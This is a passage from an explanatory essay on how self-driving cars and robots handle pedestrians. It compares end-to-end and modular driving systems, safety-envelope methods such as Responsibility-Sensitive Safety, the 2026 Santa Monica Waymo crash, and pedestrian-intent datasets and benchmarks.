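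Copying recorded driving works best in situations that the recordings cover well. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common way to address this limit. Developers first train a network to imitate people, then improve it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The rewards can favour larger safety margins, and simulation can supply dangerous scenes that are rare on real roads. This helps with the child and the ball if the simulated child behaves like a real one.

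### Tesla's argument

Tesla announced in 2023 that it would switch to an approach similar to that of Wayve, an early developer of end-to-end driving, according to Fortune (2025). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a computer vision conference in October 2025. Elluswamy said that Tesla used to build explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but that the interface between perception and planning was "very ill-defined" and could lose critical information. It was also hard to pass uncertainty through every stage. Elluswamy's written version, which the personal blog qwagrox reproduces, adds that prediction isn't cleanly separated from perception and planning either.

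Elluswamy also thinks that driving involves judgements that engineers cannot write down well but that a network can learn from human driving. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and people's preferences vary with the speed and the situation. In one of the talk's examples, a car moves into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule against entering that lane would usually be right, but the exceptions are hard to list.

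Two further examples concern intent. In one clip, a car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, although Elluswamy says there was no risk of a collision. In another, the car reverses and drives round some geese that are standing still. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports the accompanying claim that the system can interpret whether animals intend to cross or stay put, which is difficult to code by hand.

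The clips fit that claim, but also a simpler explanation. The chickens were walking and the geese were not, so the network could have told them apart by predicting that each bird would keep doing what it was doing. A driver would find it hard to predict a goose that stands still and then sets off, or the woman who pauses at the kerb before crossing. The company also chose the clips. They show that an end-to-end network can behave sensibly around animals, but not how often it does so or what information it uses.

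A stronger example for Tesla is a clip in which a car ahead spins out of control. The Tesla began braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car had hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. Elluswamy argues that this requires a lot of data on rare events. The clip is good evidence that the system can anticipate what a skidding car will do, but not what its driver wants.

### Waymo's argument

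Waymo accepts much of this. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), it said it had moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. It wants data, "rather than brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant. The disagreement is over whether a single network should turn pixels into steering commands with no intermediate output that people can read.

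Waymo keeps readable objects and a separate validation layer alongside the learned model. It explained in December 2025 that corrections still pass through the whole model during training, as they do in an end-to-end network. According to the August post, the validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

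Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo gives no figures for their performance. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its long head start. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, which is strong evidence for its system as a whole. But this comparison doesn't separate the contribution of the readable outputs or the validation layer from that of the sensors, the maps and the learned model.

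Neither company's account mentions a variable for a pedestrian's goal, intention or attention. Waymo's object "attributes" might include one, such as whether a person is looking at the car, but the posts don't list them. Waymo's posts come closest when they describe a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which gives the driving system hints about unusual scenes. Their example is a police officer directing traffic, where the system must understand the intent behind the hand signals. Elluswamy also speaks of understanding intent, but doesn't say that any part of Tesla's network represents it separately. So neither company's record can settle whether safe driving requires explicit models of intention.

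### A theorem about world models

A network with no intention variable might still contain an intention model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar-sounding result, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In the theorem, it means an approximation of the probability that the world moves from one state to another when the agent takes a given action.

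The conclusion depends on some strong premises, and a car near the woman at the kerb does not fit them well.

| What the theorem assumes | A car near the woman |
|---|---|
| The agent observes the complete state of the world | Her goal, and whether she has noticed the car, are hidden |
| What happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action | The car may need to remember that she walked past a signalled crossing |
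| The number of states is finite, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change | Streets are open-ended, a fatal collision is irreversible, and habits change |
| The agent accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps | A driving network may accept little more than a route |
| For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 - δ) times the best possible | Nobody knows the best possible chance, least of all in rare situations |

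The proof questions the agent by offering it choices. In simplified form, suppose the agent can succeed by making an outcome occur at most k times in a series of tries, or by making it occur more than k times, and has to commit itself with its first action. A competent agent picks the option with the better odds. By varying k and noting where the choice flips, an observer can estimate how probable the outcome is. The agent's choices therefore contain the probability, even if no component stores it as a number. The estimate has a guaranteed accuracy:

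|estimated P - true P| ≤ √(2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)))

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. If P is instead 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some rare transitions, which may include a child running into the road.

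They also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes can be perfectly competent without a world model, but a useful car has to look further ahead. In an experiment with a simulated world of 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Agents that do not meet the theorem's competence assumption may therefore still contain more knowledge than the theorem guarantees.

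None of this amounts to a model of the woman's intentions, because the goals in the theorem belong to the machine and the people around it are part of the environment. A car could satisfy the theorem's conclusion with a vast table of the chances that someone in a given place and posture will be in the road a second later. The table could be accurate without dividing people into those who want to cross and those who don't. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also implies that even perfect transition probabilities would not identify a single set of goals.

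The assumption of full observation is especially important here because people's goals and attention are hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it saw only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. However, a model that predicts what the agent will observe next need not separately represent what a pedestrian has noticed. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

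A more modest argument for implicit intention models needs no theorem. If people who have seen the car behave differently from people who haven't, and the camera shows the difference, then a network that distinguishes the two groups will forecast better, so training pushes it towards making that distinction. Whether a particular network has learned to do so has to be checked for that network, and researchers have begun to examine networks' internal workings.

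### What researchers have found inside driving networks

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Taş and Wagner trained probes on their trajectory predictors to identify a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type, such as pedestrian or vehicle. The probes were mostly accurate. For one network trained on Waymo's data, the speed probe gave the right category about 95% of the time. The researchers could also change a forecast by editing the network's activity. Shifting it in the direction that corresponded to lower speed made the predicted path slower, by close to the amount they intended.

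This is good evidence that a predictor's internal representations can be orderly enough to read and adjust. But speed and acceleration were already in the input, and a network can preserve them without inferring what a person wants, so the result is poor evidence that the predictor models intentions.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested whether three trained networks held information about where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, which was not in the input. One network had learned to drive by copying recorded drivers, one had learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, and one predicted trajectories. Probes generally predicted the future positions better from the networks' internal activity than from the raw input, so training had produced some information about the future. With more data, the two driving networks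 also became better at disregarding distant vehicles.

Less encouragingly, the imitating network's signal about the other vehicle became clear only in the last second before a collision. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that second and, on the earlier assumptions, needs 21 metres to stop. The network trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for firm conclusions. Both networks also drove worse when the researchers removed every other vehicle from the scene, even though this should have made driving easier. Apparently they had come to depend on the presence of traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

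Jeon and colleagues then edited the internal forecast. In some scenes they made another vehicle's predicted position overlap with the car's path, and in others they corrected a mistaken prediction. The car's plan, which they read with another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for the trajectory predictor. Because changing the forecast often changed the plan, this is the most direct evidence so far that an implicit forecast inside a network can serve the same purpose as an explicit one. But the forecast covered the positions of vehicles, not the intentions of people. The probes also divided the road into squares 12.5 metres wide, so a single square could contain both the woman on the pavement and the lane she might step into.

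Gagvani and colleagues did include pedestrians. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the planner's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They edited photographs to add pedestrians or stop signs, or to turn green lights red, and recorded which features responded. They then amplified those features directly and measured whether the planned path involved more braking. Braking changed in the direction the edited image would suggest in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. The planner clearly reacts to some things in the image, but the features that respond to a pedestrian are only weakly linked to braking.

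The same study reports that groups of features reveal "route intent" with 98.3% accuracy. Route intent here means the instruction to the car to go straight, left or right, which the planner received as an input. It does not include other people's intentions.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied sparse autoencoders to two larger driving models and found features that respond to a car ahead. In one model, these features influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front is often queuing at a junction, so the association would help on most journeys, but a stationary car does not reliably indicate a red light. A network could learn a similar shortcut about people, such as assuming that everyone near a bus stop will stay there.

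No probe in these four studies was trained to detect a pedestrian's goal or whether someone had noticed the car. Researchers could train such probes if they had recordings with reliable labels for what people were looking at or trying to do. So far, the claim that driving networks contain implicit models of intention is plausible but largely untested.

### Can engineers check an implicit model?

Critics object that an implicit model is hard to check because it has no explicit estimate of a person's intentions that engineers can look up after a near miss. Motzkus and Bernhard write that end-to-end training removes the interfaces that let engineers test each module. Engineers must then change the data, retrain the network and see whether the fault has gone, guided mainly by guesswork. They lose these tests because the interfaces are removed, not because intentions are left out. An ordinary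 trajectory predictor gives a probability that a person will enter the road, and engineers can compare it with how often people do, without estimating anyone's intentions.

Elluswamy replies that an end-to-end network can produce readable outputs too. Engineers can prompt Tesla's model for objects, traffic lights, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in plain language. These outputs help engineers find faults in perception, but Elluswamy says that the control actions are the only outputs that matter in the car. A readable output might correctly show that a woman is about to cross while the planned path takes no account of her. To rule that out, an engineer would need to change the internal information behind the readable output and see whether the path changed, much as Jeon and colleagues did.

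Another reply is to test the network's behaviour without examining its internal activity. Tesla reruns old failures in a simulator that generates video. In the talk's example, an earlier version of the software had driven a bit too close to a pedestrian, and a newer network moved aside as soon as the person emerged from behind a car. The same method could test for sensitivity to attention. An engineer could show the network two versions of a scene that differed only in whether a pedestrian was looking at the car or at her phone. If the car's path never changed across thousands of such pairs, the network would not be using that cue, even if its internal activity represented it. The method depends on realistic images, and Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits can distort the results. It also covers only the situations that someone thought to test, and advocates of learning make the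 same complaint about hand-written lists of goals.

Engineers can sometimes repair the faults they find inside a learned model. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features associated with errors improved a model's scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. But they found that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible, so this kind of inspection can reveal faults but can't rule out others.

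Waymo's reply is to check the path instead of the reasoning behind it. This is the most practical of the replies, because a car can reject a dangerous path in time even if nobody ever learns why the network proposed it. However, Waymo describes this validation layer as itself "AI-based", and doesn't say what it assumes about where people may move. That assumption affects which paths the check rejects. A path that passes a metre from the kerb at 50 km/h is safe if the woman stays where she is, but if the check allows for her stepping out at any moment, the car has to slow down or move over, whatever the network has inferred about her.

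## The case for limiting speed and distance without reading intentions

Advocates of safety envelopes would design the car for that possibility. If the car can stop in time whatever the woman at the kerb does, a wrong guess about her intentions can't injure her. The planner can still use such a guess to give passengers a smoother ride, for instance by slowing early when she seems likely to cross.

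### Stopping in time

A car that has to stop first travels at its original speed v for a reaction time t_r, while the system detects the hazard and applies the brakes. It then slows at a rate a:

stopping distance = v × t_r + v² / (2a)

The stopping distances given earlier assume a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car needs 14.5 metres to stop at 25 mph, almost four times the 3.7 metres it needs at 10 mph.

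Suppose the woman needs a time t to get from where she is standing into the car's path. If the car will pass her in less than t, she can't get in front of it, though she might walk into its side. If it is farther away than its stopping distance, it can stop. The danger lies in between. When t is one second and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a collision can happen if she sets off while the car is between 14 and 21 metres away, a stretch that lasts about half a second. The stretch disappears if the stopping distance is no longer than v × t, which gives a speed limit:

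v ≤ 2a × (t - t_r)

Increasing t from 1 second to 1.5 seconds raises the limit from 25 km/h (7 m/s) to 50 km/h. If she accelerates from a standstill at 2 m/s², that extra half second requires another 1.25 metres between her and the car's path. On a wide enough road, a car can therefore protect her by moving over instead of slowing down.

The formula gives no usable speed when t is shorter than the reaction time. A child who runs out at 3 m/s from between parked cars, a metre from the moving car's path, reaches that path in a third of a second. Driving more slowly shortens the dangerous stretch and softens the impact, but no speed removes the risk completely.

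### Everywhere a person could be

Engineers extend this reasoning to two dimensions with a reachable set, which contains every position a person could occupy at a given moment without exceeding assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If the woman can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction from a standstill, her reachable set is a disc with a radius of 1 metre after one second and 2.25 metres after one and a half. If she is already walking, the disc moves at her current velocity as it grows. The planner rejects any path on which the car would, at any moment, touch the disc for that moment.

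Fisac and colleagues built a drone that used a map of where a person would probably be and allowed a small chance of collision. A reachable set contains no probabilities, so a step into the road and a step towards the bus stop count equally, and the car needs no list of goals, no priors and no β. But the set soon becomes very large. Even if the woman never runs faster than 3 m/s, her disc has a radius of almost 7 metres after three seconds, enough to cover the pavement and most of an ordinary street.

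A planner that had to avoid the whole disc several seconds ahead could hardly drive through a town, but it can use a weaker check. At every moment, the car needs one emergency manoeuvre, usually braking in its lane, that keeps it clear of everyone's reachable set until it stops. While it follows its normal path, it keeps searching for the next such manoeuvre, and it brakes if it can't find one. On the earlier assumptions, a car at 25 km/h stops in 1.5 seconds, so only 1.5 seconds of the woman's possible movement matter. She could still walk into the stationary car, but most designs of this kind permit that.

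### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car on a busy motorway can't guard against everything other cars could physically do. If the cars in front, behind and on both sides all close in at once, it can do nothing, and it can rule this out only by staying off the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts from this example. In its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car prepares for the worst that others could reasonably do, which is less than the worst they could physically do. The model expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as formulas.

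They wanted formulas because they doubted that test driving could show a car to be safe. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A proof about the car's rules would still hold after such changes, as long as the new software obeyed the rules.

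The simplest rule covers one car following another. The rear car must keep at least this distance, or zero if the result is negative:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_acc × ρ² + (v_r + a_acc × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) - v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a_acc throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the theory, Hasuo (2022) gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a_acc, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. With these values, if both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the rear car must stay about 18 metres back.

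Once the gap has become too short and the response time has passed, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. The proof is by induction. Every dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the response brings the car without a collision to either another safe gap or a standstill. Hasuo points out that this is useful because it replaces a question about the future with a condition the car can check now. The car also checks each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of what ten road users might do.

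The rules for pedestrians depend on the type of road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a car has to allow for a standing person setting off in any direction. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person would cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but their formula gives only about 5 metres with the same parameters.

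On roads where cars have priority, a car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there, as will people waiting to cross at a red light. If a pedestrian steps out anyway and the car is far enough away to stop, it must let her cross. The car must also avoid any collision it can avoid without causing another, even when someone else has broken the rules. To plan the manoeuvre, it uses a crude forecast that the other party will continue its present motion.

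If the woman is standing beside a road of this second kind and steps out when the car is 15 metres away at 50 km/h, the car brakes after half a second and, on the earlier assumptions, hits her at about 32 km/h. Under RSS the car is not responsible, because the rules allowed it to drive as though she would stay on the pavement. RSS guarantees that a car obeying the rules will not be to blame for a collision, but it does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

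### Robots in factories

Industrial robots offer a purer version of the idea, because a robot arm can stop without blocking a road. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows or stops before she can reach it. ISO, the international standards body, set out the method in a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The required distance is roughly

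S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

The person approaches at speed v_h for the whole time the robot takes to react, T_r, and to stop, T_s. The robot moves towards the person at v_r while it reacts, then travels a further distance B while braking. C is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand could reach before the sensors detect it. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, designers commonly set v_h to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. ISO has since revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, so designers of real installations need the exact terms of the current edition.

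A robot arm moving at 1 m/s might react in 0.1 seconds and take another 0.3 to stop. With a margin of 20 centimetres, it has to keep about 1.1 metres from the nearest person. If it slows to a quarter of that speed and braking time shrinks in proportion, the distance falls to about half a metre. The robot can keep working as a technician approaches by gradually slowing down. The formula is the same whether she has come to repair the robot or is looking for a dropped pen.

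Limiting speed and distance without reading intentions is easier in a factory than on a street. The employer decides who comes in and trains them, stopping a robot arm loses only some production, and a fence can keep people from appearing suddenly at close range. On a street, a child can come out from behind a parked vehicle a few metres ahead.

### The Santa Monica crash

This happened on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north at 17 mph with nobody inside. The road was dry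 and the weather clear. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch had ended about 12 metres to the south. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the girl was running towards the school.

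Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report, a trade publication, called this difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

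The comparison is at least plausible. If the car and the human both braked at 7 m/s², the car would have had to react only about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit the child at 6 mph rather than 14, which is a modest advantage to expect of a computer. But the comparison assumes that both were doing 17 mph. A parent who knew the street might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars at drop-off time, though plenty of people would have driven faster. Billy Riggs, who studies driverless cars at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe.

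The stopping-distance formula gives a rough idea of how much the car's speed mattered. The NTSB has not published the car's reaction time or braking rate. If they were 0.5 seconds and 7 m/s², an impact at 6 mph means the girl came into view about 7.4 metres ahead. The table shows what would have happened at other speeds with the same reaction time and braking rate.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Result if a child appears 7.4 m ahead |
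|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 3.7 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 6.6 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 7.9 m | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 10.2 m | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 14.5 m | Hits the child at 22 mph |

On these assumptions, the car needed another half a metre to stop, and it would have stopped in time if it had been driving 1 mph slower. Different reaction times and braking rates change the distances, but the result stays about as sensitive to speed. A slower car might also have missed the child because she came from its left and had almost reached its right-hand side. At the legal limit of 25 mph, the car would have hit her nearly four times as fast.

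A model of intentions could not have helped before the girl appeared, because the car had nobody to observe, and once she appeared it could only brake. A car could, however, have predicted that a hidden child was likely. It was half past eight, there was a school round the corner, and the parked and queuing vehicles had probably just brought children to it. A rule such as "drive at 10 mph past a queue outside a school" uses this information without estimating what any individual wants. Advocates of goal inference can fairly reply that the rule works because of a goal, since children at that hour are trying to reach the school and some will cross the road to get there. But the designers would have taken that goal into account when they wrote the rule, so the car would not have needed a variable for it.

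NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, so its question is more about the choice of 17 mph than the braking. It also asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children, and requested renderings of the paths the car had predicted for other road users. The answers have been removed from the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's preliminary account does not yet give a probable cause. The January investigation still had no reported outcome on 9 November 2026, when Reuters mentioned it in a story carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

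A limit protects people only if the car applies it reliably. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, a rule that protects children whether or not anyone can see them or guess where they are going. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. In Austin, Texas, one did so while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the fault, but most of the incidents took place after the company said the fix was complete. NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked.

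### Who decides what is reasonable?

Critics of safety envelopes object that limits on what people will "reasonably" do are themselves predictions about behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues largely concede this, writing that their parameters amount to assumptions about other road users and that if the car in front brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails and there may be an accident. Setting b_max extremely high would avoid the problem, but then a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop dead. With Hasuo's other values, the gap at 50 km/h would grow from 18 metres to about 30, which would make traffic worse.

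The assumptions about pedestrians are less obvious and probably matter more. The acceleration limit of 2 m/s² seems generous for most adults, since it is about two-thirds of the figure the paper quotes for the sprinter Usain Bolt. But the 50-centimetre circle also depends on the woman starting to slow down after half a second. This assumes she has noticed the car, although the model was supposed to work without assumptions about her attention. If she is reading her phone and hasn't noticed it, she has no reason to slow down and will leave the circle in less than a second.

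Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat hidden pedestrians similarly. They say a car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not jump out, because otherwise it could hardly pass a parked car at normal speed. Applied without exceptions, this assumption would have permitted 17 mph in Santa Monica, and 25 mph as well. Their model lets designers vary the assumed speed of hidden road users with the place and the conditions, so designers could choose a stricter setting near schools. The mathematics doesn't determine that setting, so somebody has to know how often children run out from between cars outside schools and decide how much delay is worth accepting to protect them.

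Defenders reply that such assumptions are much easier to check than estimates of a person's intentions, such as a 58% chance that a particular woman will cross. A limit on braking or walking speed is a published number that applies to everyone. Engineers can count how often people exceed it in recorded traffic without knowing what any of them wanted, and regulators can debate it before the cars are on the road, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend. Hasuo compares the rules to contracts that each road user follows and can rely on others to follow, and says that investigators can see after a crash who broke them.

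I find this reply convincing for cars that follow other cars, where physics largely determines the safe distance. It is weaker at the kerb, where a car keeps its speed by assuming that people on the pavement will stay there, and some do not. RSS gives the car priority in these cases, which determines who is at fault when someone steps into the road but doesn't make that less likely to happen.

A designer could combine the two approaches by letting an estimate of intention make the limits stricter but never looser. A car would slow down for a woman who seemed about to cross, and keep to the ordinary limit for one who seemed likely to stay where she was. Errors in the estimate would then cause delays but would not reduce safety. However, this design gives up the main practical advantage of reading intentions, which is being able to drive faster past people who are going to stay put.

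### The freezing robot

The other objection is that a machine which allows for everything people might do may never move. A delivery robot travelling along a pavement at 0.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², stops in 0.7 seconds and 0.4 metres. In that time someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.1 metres, so the robot has to stop whenever anybody is within about 1.5 metres. This is fine on a quiet street. Outside a railway station at rush hour there is always somebody that close, and slowing to 0.2 m/s only reduces the distance to 0.7 metres, so the robot stays still until the crowd clears.

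Trautman and Krause argued in 2010 that better forecasts of where each person is going would not solve this freezing robot problem. Even with a perfect forecast for each person, the robot would find no wide enough gap in a dense enough crowd. People get through such crowds because they make room for each other, for example by turning a shoulder or shortening a step. A planner that ignores these reactions treats every path as blocked. Trautman and Krause concluded that the robot has to model cooperation by predicting its own path and everyone else's jointly.

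This argument against safety envelopes also counts against the simpler kind of goal inference. A robot can infer that a man is heading for platform 4 without being able to predict that he will step aside.

Defenders of envelopes answer that a light, slow robot doesn't need a guarantee against all contact, because brushing against someone at 0.2 m/s does little harm. Engineers can limit the robot's weight and motor force and let it keep moving, but they have no similar option for a car.

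On roads, traffic rules can secure the cooperation a car needs from other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car must never affect anyone else, since such a car would block traffic. Under RSS, a car may move into a tight gap if the driver behind has room to respond with reasonable braking. The car relies on that driver to obey a general duty, without estimating how obliging they are. Pavements and station halls have few such rules, so this approach doesn't help the delivery robot.

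### Passing people without knowing where they are going

*Winding Through* (Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) accepts that cooperation matters in crowds, but proposes that a robot can cooperate without a detailed model of anyone. When two people meet in a corridor, each needs to know on which side the other will pass. If both keep changing sides, they keep blocking each other. A robot that picks a side early and sticks to it makes passing easier for everyone.

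Their planner measures this with an angle. Imagine an arrow from the robot to an approaching person. As they pass each other, the arrow swings round, anticlockwise if they pass on the right and clockwise if they pass on the left. Adding up the changes in its angle, Δθ, and dividing by a full turn gives the winding number:

λ = (1 / 2π) × Σ Δθ

If the person starts directly ahead and ends up directly behind, the arrow has made half a turn, so λ is 0.5 or -0.5. The sign shows which side they pass on, and the size shows how much of the pass is complete. The measure is topological, meaning it depends on how the two paths wind around each other and not on their exact shapes.

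For each path the robot might take, the planner assumes that people will keep their present speed and direction, and calculates λ for everyone in front of the robot. It then adds up three costs. One penalises ending up far from the robot's destination, another penalises intruding on people's personal space, and the third rewards progress in passing:

passing cost = -(1 / n) × Σ λ²

Here n is the number of people. Because λ is squared, the reward doesn't favour passing on one side over the other. Suppose a woman is approaching and starts to drift to the robot's left. If the robot continues to the right, the arrow might swing by 40 degrees over the next second, while cutting back across her path might swing it by only 10, so the first path earns 16 times the reward. As the two get closer, changing sides becomes less attractive, and the robot's choice becomes easier for her to see.

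Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on a Honda robot that balances on a single ball. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space at about walking pace while three to five people walked between assigned zones. They compared the planner with established methods, including a network trained by trial and error, and report that it kept the robot significantly farther from people while taking a similar time to reach the destination. The planner used about the simplest possible forecast and had no information about where anyone was going.

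This is good evidence that a robot can move smoothly through a small group without inferring goals. The planner does assume that people in general are walking somewhere and will cooperate. The paper also describes the robot as aligning itself with people's "estimated passing intentions", but the robot estimates these from present movement and has no separate variable for what a person has decided. Trautman and Krause may therefore be right that cooperation is the cure, but it doesn't follow that the robot must model each person's mind.

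The result supports simple prediction more than safety envelopes. Assuming constant velocity gives a best guess about where people will go, rather than a limit on where they could go, and the planner weighs personal space against progress, so it doesn't enforce a minimum distance. The experiment measured clearance among a handful of cooperative adults who knew a robot was there. Neither the forecast nor the assumption of cooperation holds for a person who suddenly turns round or hasn't seen the robot. At 0.8 m/s, a separate rule that stops the robot when someone comes too close can handle most such cases, because the robot can stop in less than half a metre.

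## What pedestrian-intent datasets measure and how far predictors generalise

Researchers have mostly used two dashcam datasets, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving, 2017) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation, 2019), to test whether machines can predict if a person will stay at the kerb or is about to step out. The same group made both datasets.

The JAAD dataset consists of 346 clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, cut from about 240 hours of driving, according to *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016). Most of the clips come from Europe and the rest from North America. *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) counts 2,786 pedestrians in the dataset, 686 of them with behaviour labels. These labels record, for example, whether a person is walking or standing. They also record whether the person's head is turned towards the car, according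 to *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018).

JAAD contains clips chosen because pedestrians and drivers interact in them, so most of the people with behaviour labels cross. Researchers therefore use the dataset in two versions. JAADbeh contains the people with behaviour labels, and JAADall adds about 2,100 others who are visible but away from the road and not crossing (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025, *TrajFusionNet*).

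PIE is six hours of continuous footage with 1,842 labelled pedestrians. It includes everyone close enough to the road, whether or not they seem to want to cross, and it records the car's exact speed. But all of it was filmed in Toronto, in daylight and clear weather.

### What people wanted and what they did

The PIE dataset includes human judgements of pedestrians' intentions. People watched clips that stopped before the outcome was clear and judged whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. The dataset stores their combined answers separately from the label for what the pedestrian then did. A pedestrian who wants to cross but lets the car go first can therefore have a high intention rating and still be labelled "not crossing".

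These ratings are observers' opinions, like those of the volunteers in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, and nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) describes PIE++, an extension for which five professional annotators added reasons, such as the pedestrian ignoring the car or giving way to it. These reasons come closer to describing attention and goals, but they are also observers' interpretations.

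Most benchmarks ignore the ratings of intention and score predictions against whether the pedestrian crosses. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines a "ground-truth intention label" that is 1 if the pedestrian crosses and 0 if not. This is practical because anyone can check the label against the recording, every dataset can include it without the need to hire raters, and collisions result from what pedestrians do rather than what they want.

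### The standard task

Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos set out the usual test in 2021. A model receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, and predicts whether the pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres in that time and needs 21 metres to stop, so a correct warning would often come early enough.

Papers report several scores. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision is the share of "crossing" predictions that come true, and recall is the share of people who cross that the model catches. F1 combines precision and recall:

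F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

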